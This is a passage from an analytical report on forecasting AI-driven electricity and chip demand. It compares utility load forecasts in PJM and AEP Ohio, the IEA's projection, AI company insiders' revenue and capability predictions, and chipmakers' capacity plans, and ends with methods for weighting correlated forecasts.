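AEP Ohio also had 12.2 GW of contracts from before the tariff, which brings its total to 17.9 GW. Even this reduced total is more than ten times the July 2025 peak of 1.7 GW for data centers in the whole AEP zone, which includes parts of other states. *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff found some double-counting in AEP Ohio's expected growth as late as March 2026.

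AEP's forecasts for all its PJM territory changed in timing as well as size. In September 2024 it asked PJM to add 17.9 GW by 2030, saying it had "a great deal of confidence" in the request. A year later it asked for 11.2 GW by 2030 but 26.1 GW eventually. The large changes were in load without contracts. AEP's forecast for 2029, which depended on signed agreements, rose from 8.1 to 9.2 GW over the same year.

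Requests fell in Ohio but surged in Texas. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* reports that AEP's expected additions across all its utilities doubled to 56 GW by February 2026. Its chief executive said they were "not speculative" because customers had signed agreements for all of them. But Texas accounted for 36 GW, up from 13 GW in the fall, and Utility Dive described the agreements there as letters of agreement. According to AEP's account of its methods, such a letter covers only the cost of connecting the customer, while a full service contract also commits the customer to buy electricity for years. If the letters in Texas are similar, customers there have risked much less than those who signed in Ohio.

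Other utilities are copying the Ohio approach. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) cites Berkeley Lab research that found a sharp increase in such tariffs since early 2025. These tariffs should make requests more informative, but a utility that applied Ohio's survival rate of about 19% to requests that already required a deposit would probably forecast too little demand.

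### Higher bills or too little power

Critics object that other customers pay for forecasts that turn out too high. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues in *Speculative Forecasts Drive Real Costs as Grid Expansion Accelerates* (2026) that utilities gain financially from forecasting high demand, since they earn regulated returns on what they build, and that AEP Ohio's tariff now lends credibility to inflated figures. It also says that AEP Ohio admitted in a filing that its earlier 30 GW figure was "purely speculative". The association represents large electricity users, who want low bills, but consumer advocates have made similar complaints.

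Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents households, tested the requests that utilities had sent to PJM another way, by comparing the cost of the data centers with planned investment. The requests implied 32 GW of new data centers by 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, building them in PJM's area alone would cost roughly $1 trillion, far more than investment plans for the entire country could support. This was a good objection, and PJM cut the requests because of its own national check. The objection applies less to the forecast that PJM published in January 2026.

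Demand forecasts affect customers' bills in two ways. Utilities build power lines for the customers they expect, and PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available at future peaks. According to Kowalski, the charges from those auctions have risen more than tenfold since May 2025. A utility can use a contract with a data center to recover the cost of a line built for it, but the contract doesn't compensate other customers for higher auction prices. PJM now lets only firm projects affect the auctions. In August 2026, Ohio's regulator ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from data centers' effect on energy prices (PUCO, 2026).

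PJM's planners are more worried about running short of power. Asim Haque, a PJM executive, called the manufacturers' view that load growth is not real "both naive and irresponsible". S&P Global (2026) projects that PJM will be 15 GW short of supply by 2030, because old plants that can run on demand are closing faster than dependable new ones open.

Such a shortage depends on the load forecast as well as the supply of power plants. Utility Dive reported that PJM had cut its forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced the expected shortfall in its reserves to 2.6 GW. Another cut of the same size would have eliminated the shortfall. PJM also cut its forecasts for 2026 and 2028, by 1.6% and 2.6%, partly because of stricter checks on data centers and partly because it lowered its expectations for electric vehicles and the economy.

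As in the 1970s, the cost of building too much depends on how fast demand grows afterwards. If PJM built 10 GW too much, demand would catch up in less than two years at the forecast growth rate of 3.6% a year, but would take about six years at 1%.

PJM is changing its forecasting method again. *Inputs and Modeling* (Mooney, 2026) lists plans for an independent forecast of data-center demand, an informal review by state governments and more detailed questions about each project. The next forecast is due in January 2027. If the independent forecast uses evidence such as chip deliveries, it could reveal errors that utilities share because the same developers have approached all of them.

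### The IEA's worldwide projection

The IEA starts from global electricity use rather than from requests to connect to the grid. In November 2026 it projected that data centers' use would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts data centers' use in 2025 at about 485 TWh, so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year.

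The IEA has barely changed its projection of data centers' electricity use in 2030, while US forecasts have jumped. In April 2025 it projected about 945 TWh worldwide, 5–6% less than it does now. The IEA's years of underestimating solar power aren't much of a guide to data centers, where the main danger for forecasters may be overestimating demand by counting projects that nobody builds.

PJM's forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If data centers use 80% of their peak demand on average, PJM's figures convert to energy as follows:

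- load in 2025: 8.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 57 TWh, about 12% of the world total
- growth by 2030: 30 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 210 TWh, about 41% of the increase that the IEA projects for the world

The PJM and IEA forecasts can both be right only if PJM's share of the world's data-center electricity more than doubles in five years. PJM expects its share of US data centers to rise, but every other region with a long line of requests also expects rapid growth. The 30 GW figure is also the upper end of PJM's range. It seems more likely that PJM's forecast is too high, the IEA's is too low, or both, than that so much of the world's growth will happen in one part of the United States.

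### Weak demand or blocked projects

Load in 2030 could fall short of the forecasts even if demand for AI is as strong as expected. The IEA expects delays in grid connections, and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, to limit growth. It says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

Local opposition can also stop projects. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July 2026, and that the industry feared other states would follow. In November, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Utilities in these places may have correctly forecast how much power customers wanted and still see none of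 that load.

| Why load falls short | Evidence to look for | Was AI demand weaker than expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate request | The same customer builds at another site | No |
| Grid delay | The customer has signed a contract and is waiting | No |
| Local opposition | The project ends after a refused permit or a moratorium | No |
| Power plant on site | The data center runs but buys little from the grid | No |
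| Shortage of chips | The building has power but few servers | No |
| Too few users | The customer leaves servers idle, cuts its plans everywhere or pays to leave its contract | Yes |

The first five causes still matter to a utility, because it can lose money on an unused power line whatever the reason. But only the last counts as an overestimate of demand when judging how well utilities foresee AI itself. Several causes can also overlap, since a developer that has begun to doubt its plans may blame a slow connection.

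It isn't yet clear why 7.4 GW of demand dropped out in Ohio between the paid studies and the signed contracts. If the same companies built as much in Texas or Indiana, AEP Ohio lost customers to other grids. If they reduced their plans everywhere, the utility had overestimated demand for AI. Finding out would require matching customers' names across utilities, which confidentiality agreements often prevent.

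## What do AI insiders expect, and how good have their forecasts been?

AI insiders, the leaders and staff of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, forecast their companies' revenue, the computing power they will need and what AI will be able to do by a certain date. The few revenue forecasts that outsiders can check were slightly too low. Most of the famous predictions about AI's abilities that have come due gave dates that were too early. The revenue and computing forecasts are more useful to utilities and chipmakers, but both depend on how capable insiders expect AI to become.

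### Revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Anthropic had reportedly projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Actual operating profit was $974 million. The revenue projection was 6% below actual revenue (a forecast ratio of 0.94 and a log error of −0.06), while assuming no change from the first quarter would have given a log error of −0.89. However, part of the quarter was probably over when Anthropic made the projection.

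Another forecast was even easier to meet, because Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had already passed $47 billion in May. The company told investors that the rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported. It almost certainly did, since third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

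Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder prediction in December 2025, when he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI still led in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue of about $5.7 billion to Anthropic's $4.7 billion. But Amodei was very probably right, because OpenAI would have had to nearly triple its revenue in six months to stay ahead in the third quarter.

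Some growth figures are easy to misread, as UUNET's were in the 1990s. InterCapital reported that Amodei had said the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter alone, but the run rate roughly tripled, from $9 billion to about $30 billion. Tripling every quarter would give 81-fold growth in a year (3⁴), so 80-fold was presumably an annualized rate.

### Computing power

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on computing, according to Rijo's account of the filing. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

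These contracts are capacity plans rather than demand forecasts, but they give some idea of the demand Anthropic expects. Spread evenly over 20 years, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. If most of the payments fall in the first ten years, Anthropic will need much more revenue than it has now.

Anthropic seems to have underestimated how much computing power it would need in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. The company gave this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter. If it had foreseen the demand, it would presumably have signed longer contracts earlier, unless its suppliers were late or had nothing to sell.

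Because a shortage is so damaging to Anthropic, it has reason to contract for more than its median forecast of demand, so the contracts may overstate the demand it thinks is most likely. TSMC has the opposite incentive, to plan for less than its median forecast.

### Altman's 36 factories

In late 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began asking investors, governments and chipmakers to build computing capacity on a much larger scale than anyone had planned. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious Pplan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), he told TSMC's executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, 36 chip factories and additional data centers. The executives reportedly found this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro".

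The figures in this story come from two anonymous people briefed on the conversation, and the nickname comes from only one of them. OpenAI denied that it had ever considered multitrillion-dollar projects and said it was exploring projects in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

After TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, the company's chief, C.C. Wei, said Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe" (Business Insider, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says*, 2024). TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that unnamed customers were asking for three, five or even ten factories, and that he could hardly believe it (TechPowerUp, quoting Nikkei). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* reports that the company feared it could not keep so many factories at least 80% busy.

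TSMC has built far fewer than 36 factories since then. The Times put the cost of one at up to $43 billion, and at that price 36 would cost about $1.5 trillion. TSMC's capital spending from 2024 to 2026, including what it still plans to spend this year, is $131–135 billion, which would pay for about three.

The present shortage doesn't show that the world needed all 36 factories. If the shortage is as large as the 30–50% an analyst suggested in July, several more would probably be enough for now. But Altman was talking about many years, so his figure could still turn out to be more accurate than it looks now.

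Altman's requests for electricity look more realistic in hindsight. When OpenAI told Japanese officials in 2024 that it was seeking 5 GW, one of them reportedly laughed. According to Fortune (2024), 5 GW is about the output of five nuclear reactors and up to 100 times what a standard large data center needs. The head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard that Altman wanted five to seven data centers of that size, or 25–35 GW in total.

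Two years later, Anthropic alone had agreements for up to 10 GW, and PJM expected data centers in its area to need up to 30 GW more by 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that by September 2025 a crew of 6,400 was working on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank planned five more complexes. Most of this capacity is still on order or under construction, so it shows how much companies are willing to sign for rather than how much they will use.

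### What AI will be able to do

Anthropic warned investors in its November filing that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning is weaker than a forecast because it appears among the risk factors, where companies have a legal reason to mention anything that might happen.

Individual leaders have made more specific predictions. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that AI would work with humans on a Nobel prize-winning discovery within 12 months, that companies run solely by AI would have millions of dollars in revenue within 18 months, and that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. According to Gizmodo, Amodei said in early 2025 that he expected AI that is "broadly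 better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The views of ordinary staff are harder to find. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These percentages don't measure how likely people thought the discovery was. If every employee thought it 60% likely, 100% of them might say they expected it.

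The study surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers thought it would be able to do 28% of theirs. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. The staff did not forecast 17.1% growth themselves, and the figure depends heavily on the model.

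### Two views from outside the companies

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

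The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

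| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Panel of experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
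| Panel of superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The headline year of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s, assuming their median answers can be combined.

The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting, so someone could expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradicting themselves. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably meet the panel's definition, apart from the cost limit and the need for the panel to agree. The AI Futures Project thinks such AI could well arrive before 2028, while the median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives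 this century.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's views. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that fall that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speedup was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

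One of the panel's short-range forecasts already looked too cautious by the time the survey closed. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, with more than seven months left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project has also made large revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and sharply in the November update. Three revisions in the same direction may mean that the group is slow to accept faster growth, as NERC was slow to accept the slowdown in electricity demand. But three is a small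 number, and METR's estimate could turn out to be wrong.

### Predictions that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions about AI. It had settled five of them by August 2026, and four of those missed.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
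| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Hit |

This 20% hit rate is not a fair estimate of insiders' accuracy, because the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions. The result for Altman also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. The predictions about code and agents seem to have been right about the direction but too early. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

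*AI 2027* allows a more systematic check because it contained many numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as their own scenario predicted, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, an event they expected in 24 months would take 32. Neither is a company insider now, but Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the scenario is close to what many insiders expect.

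More cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI won gold in July 2025. The experts came closer, but the institute singled out this question because the result was so surprising, so this one question can't show which group forecasts better in general.

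### Private knowledge, money and selection

Unlike outsiders, AI insiders use models before release, see how customers use them and know what their companies have ordered. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. But staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so inside knowledge of current models probably doesn't explain most of the gap in their forecasts. Anthropic's employees also do the kinds of work, especially programming, that AI does best, so a programmer and a nurse could give very different answers and both be right about their own jobs.

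Insiders also have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic published the survey ten days before it first filed publicly to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $94 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The day before Anthropic set the price, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated $70–78 a share. Each extra dollar on the share price brought in about $1.1 billion, so the company had a strong reason to encourage optimism.

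Its revenue forecasts with known outcomes were too low or about right, not exaggerated as this would suggest. However, a forecast that is easy to beat can also help raise money. A prediction about AI's abilities years from now is safer to exaggerate, because investors will have bought their shares long before anyone can check it.

Unlike the network engineers who privately doubted their industry's claims during the internet boom, Anthropic's staff seem to share their leaders' optimism, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. But the company ran and published the survey itself, and employees who own shares also benefit from optimism.

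Staff may also be optimistic because optimists are more likely to join an AI company. Selection alone could produce the result on Nobel-level discoveries, which 91% of staff expect (odds of about 10 to 1), compared with 39% of US adults (about 0.64 to 1). If working at Anthropic taught people nothing about AI, those who already expected such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as other adults to work there and answer the survey. This seems possible at a company whose founders started it because they expected AI to become very powerful. A fairer comparison would be with programmers and researchers at other companies, who are probably more optimistic than the average adult, so selection would not need to be as strong to explain the difference.

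The outside forecasts also depend partly on the insiders. METR's estimate, which changed the AI Futures Project's forecast the most, is about progress at Anthropic. Two of the project's other methods extrapolate from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and from a graph that Anthropic published. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, the AI Futures Project will probably overestimate it too.

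## How much weight should planners' AI projections get against insiders' expectations?

Planners' projections should get most of the weight on how many AI chips factories will sell in the next year or so, and almost none on when AI will match human experts. For questions in between, the weight depends on how large each group's errors are and how much the two groups' information overlaps. The overlap is large because planners base their forecasts largely on AI companies' orders.

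### What a factory plan covers

To decide whether TSMC should invest $52–56 billion in 2026, C.C. Wei needed to know whether customers would buy the wafers, but he didn't need to know whether AI would ever replace a scientist. Some of the evidence that TSMC (2026) gave investors that January was modest. One large cloud company had told Wei that AI was helping its social media business and bringing in customers, and TSMC's own use of AI had raised productivity in its factories by 1% or 2%. Gains like these can justify buying chips, but they are little evidence of whether AI will outperform experts.

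TSMC forecasts that its revenue from AI accelerators will grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it by nine or ten. That could happen because far more people use AI models much like today's, or because a few companies run huge numbers of automated researchers. AI could also improve quickly without many more chips. Suppose better software triples the useful work each chip does every year. If the number of chips also grows 50% a year, total useful work rises 4.5-fold a year, mostly because of software, which factory plans don't cover.

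Planners don't claim to see very far ahead either. Wei was asked in January whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, and he said he did not know. In July he told TSMC's investors that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip on the way. A dip in 2028 might not matter much to a factory that will run for decades, but a forecast for 2028 that missed it would be badly wrong. In October, according to 张, the company said it was too early to give an investment figure for any year after 2026. For 2027, Goldman Sachs has estimated $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

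### Factories as a limit on insiders

Capacity plans also limit what AI companies can do, because companies can't use chips that haven't been made. During a shortage, an insider's correct forecast of demand will therefore look too high, while a planner's forecast can look exactly right just because the planned capacity was built on schedule.

The limit on chip supply for 2027 is already largely fixed. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC expects to double output of its most advanced chips that year. Its second Arizona factory is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and another factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. An insider who expects to need five times as much computing power by the end of 2027 may be right about the need but still not get that much. Predictions about AI's abilities that depend on that computing power will probably come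 true later than predicted.

But the limit applies to all AI companies together, so one company can still grow faster than the total supply. If the total supply grows 50% and one company doubles its share, that company has three times as much computing power as before. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. A capacity plan is therefore strong evidence against a forecast that every AI company will grow tenfold in a year, but weak evidence against a forecast that one of them will reach a particular milestone.

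### Planners, insiders and outsiders

The usual argument for trusting planners is that they lose money if they are wrong. TSMC would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand. Utilities have less at stake, since regulators usually let them recover construction costs from customers. TSMC can also compare the orders of rival companies, which each know only their own. It now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance, so it knows their product plans, and Wei says nearly every AI company works with it.

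However, a company that is careful because its own money is at risk can still misjudge demand. The backbone companies of the 1990s went bankrupt over fiber they had paid for themselves. TSMC has also been surprised repeatedly, despite its view across the industry. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei in June calling that year's growth "insane". In October he said customers were still raising their requests, so he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

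AI insiders know what unreleased models can do, which planners can't learn from an order book. If a model in testing can finish a week's work without help, its developers can expect demand that customers have not yet thought of. This advantage probably lasts months rather than years, because today's unreleased models will be on sale next year. The most serious objection to relying on insiders is that they can't tell from a model's abilities how soon businesses will reorganize their work around it. Insiders' famous predictions have more often been too early than too late, and owning shares in their companies gives them a reason to be optimistic.

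Outside forecasters have no factories to fill and usually no shares to sell, and they can start from a base rate, meaning how often similar forecasts have failed. Half of the 18 historical forecasts from incumbents missed by a factor of about 1.9 or more, so anyone who gives a narrow range for 2030 is probably overconfident. But whether to raise or cut the AI forecasts depends on which cases count as similar. The history of mobile phones suggests raising them, and the history of fiber suggests cutting them. Base rates are therefore more useful for deciding how wide a range should be than for choosing its middle. Outsiders can also be slow to notice rapid progress, as the superforecasters were with AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad.

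### Who pays if demand falls short

Planners risk less money if their customers have promised to pay whatever happens. Memory makers have done the most to secure such promises. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI and cloud companies are increasingly signing three- to five-year contracts. The details below come from 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*.

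| Company | Long-term contracts | Protection for the memory maker |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Plans to cover 60–70% of its memory capacity, for five years at a time | Prepayments, about a quarter of them received by August 2026, and minimum prices for standard products |
| SK Hynix | About ten customers, usually for five years | Deposits and prices that vary by customer |
| Micron | 16 contracts, of which 14 are worth at least $100 billion in total | $22 billion in prepayments and financial commitments; customers pay even for chips they don't take |
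| Kioxia | Aims to cover half of its flash memory output in 2028 | Not stated |

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said earlier "long-term" agreements had lasted only 12 months and were little more than handshakes, according to 박's *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026). The new agreements have no exit clause. He also said their minimum prices guarantee a higher gross margin than Micron earned at the peak of any previous cycle.

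Under the newsvendor rule, such contracts can change a factory plan without changing anyone's forecast. In the earlier example, the best capacity was only 71 units for a planner with a median forecast of 100, because excess capacity cost three times as much as shortage. If contracts cover two-thirds of the loss from excess capacity, the two costs become equal and the best capacity rises to 100. If they cover eight-ninths, it rises to about 140, almost double the original 71.

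Micron's prepayments and commitments equal only about a fifth of the minimum value of its contracts. For the rest, it relies on customers to pay for chips they may no longer want. *存储的风险* (龙, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that casts doubt on whether they will. Chipmakers also signed long contracts during the pandemic shortage, but they renegotiated or postponed many of them when the shortage became a surplus. Microchip Technology dropped its program of long-term commitments, and its chief executive said it would not force customers to buy anything they didn't need. Suppliers have good reasons to give way, because customers would store the unwanted chips and order fewer later, and those who felt cheated might switch to a competitor.

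Memory makers therefore still carry some risk, though less than their spending suggests. TSMC may also be reducing its risk. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) said that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) described reports that TSMC had set a credit limit for each customer and wanted cash for orders above that limit. TSMC has not confirmed these reports, and one of its executives said that customers had not changed their orders. If the reports are right, TSMC doubts that all its customers will be able to pay.

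Suppliers can also take back some of the risk. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, describes industry talk that Samsung and SK Hynix might support AI customers financially. This would protect the chipmakers' future orders, but they would share the losses if those customers' investments failed. Such orders would be poor evidence of demand, because the seller would be helping to pay for them. Wei said in July that TSMC had made no such arrangements so far.

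Prepayments make insiders' expectations more believable, since an AI company that has paid for chips years ahead loses money if it doesn't need them. But they also make the supplier's new factory weaker evidence of demand, because the factory mainly shows that the customer signed a contract. Anyone who counts both the contract and the factory is counting the customer's opinion twice.

### The same orders counted several times

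An AI company's forecast can pass through four other companies before it leads to a new factory. The AI company signs a contract for computing power with a cloud company, which orders accelerators from a chip designer, which orders wafers from TSMC, which orders machines from the Dutch equipment maker ASML. If the AI company has overestimated its needs, all five may expect too much demand, so their agreement is little evidence that the forecast is right. Oracle, which sells computing power to OpenAI, had $638 billion of signed but undelivered contracts in mid-2026. The combined backlog of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than doubled in about a year, according to 龙, who also cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements. The bank thinks companies may be investing too much because they are using long contracts to secure scarce capacity, and that these contracts leave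 them more exposed if demand disappoints.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n sources have equally large errors and every pair has the same correlation r. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent sources:

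n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.6, the five companies in the chain are worth about 1.5 independent forecasters (5 ÷ 3.4). Even an unlimited number of such companies would be worth only about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that an extra correlated expert usually adds "very little".

Electricity forecasts are not a separate check either. Utilities get large-load requests from many of the same cloud and AI companies that chipmakers supply, so a utility and a chipmaker can both base their plans on one company's overestimate.

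Planners do add some information of their own when they discount their customers' requests. If customers ask TSMC for 150 units and it decides that they will need 110, the cut of about a quarter is its own judgment. TSMC doesn't publish the two totals, so outsiders can't separate its judgment from its customers' requests. Its inspections of data centers also provide some independent evidence, at least about whether customers will install the chips.

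### Calculating a weight

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts with the smallest possible error. Let s1 and s2 be the typical sizes of the two sources' log errors (their standard deviations), and let r be the correlation between those errors. The best weight on source 1 is

(s2² − r·s1·s2) ÷ (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and source 2 gets the rest. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives this by writing down the variance of the combined error and finding the weight that minimizes it. With this weight, the combined forecast is expected to be at least as accurate as the better of the two sources.

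Nobody has enough outcomes to measure s1, s2 and r for AI, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose planners' typical log error is 0.5 and insiders' is 0.8. If their errors are independent, planners get

0.8² ÷ (0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 72%

If the correlation is 0.6, they get

(0.64 − 0.24) ÷ (0.89 − 0.48) = 0.40 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 98%

Insiders lose nearly all their weight as their errors become more correlated with planners' errors. Independent errors often cancel out, but if both groups rely on the same orders, insiders mostly repeat what planners already know and add error. Above a correlation of about 0.63, the formula gives insiders a negative weight. *Too similar to combine?* argues that the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero is not optimal, but doing so seems sensible when the estimates are this rough.

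The table shows the combined forecast when planners forecast 100 units and insiders forecast 300. Because the errors are measured in logs, the log of the combined forecast is a weighted average of the logs of the two forecasts.

| Planners' error | Insiders' error | Correlation | Weight on planners | Combined forecast | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 72% | 136 | 0.42 |
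| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 98% | 103 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 28% | 221 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2% | 292 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.6, swapping the two error sizes cuts planners' weight from 98% to 2% and nearly triples the combined forecast. It therefore matters which group is more accurate, and that can differ between forecasts of chip sales and forecasts of when AI will gain new abilities.

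The formula also assumes that neither source is biased, so any known bias must be removed first. If a source's average log error has been b, its corrected forecast is the original divided by e^b. TSMC's January guidance for its total revenue was too low in both 2025 and 2026, with an average log error of −0.09, so the correction would raise the next forecast by about 9%. Removing bias can also change the weights. Suppose insiders' typical error of 0.8 consists of a constant overestimate of 0.6 and a random part of 0.53 (the squares add up to 0.64). If the two sources' errors are independent, removing the constant part lowers planners' weight from 72% to 53%.

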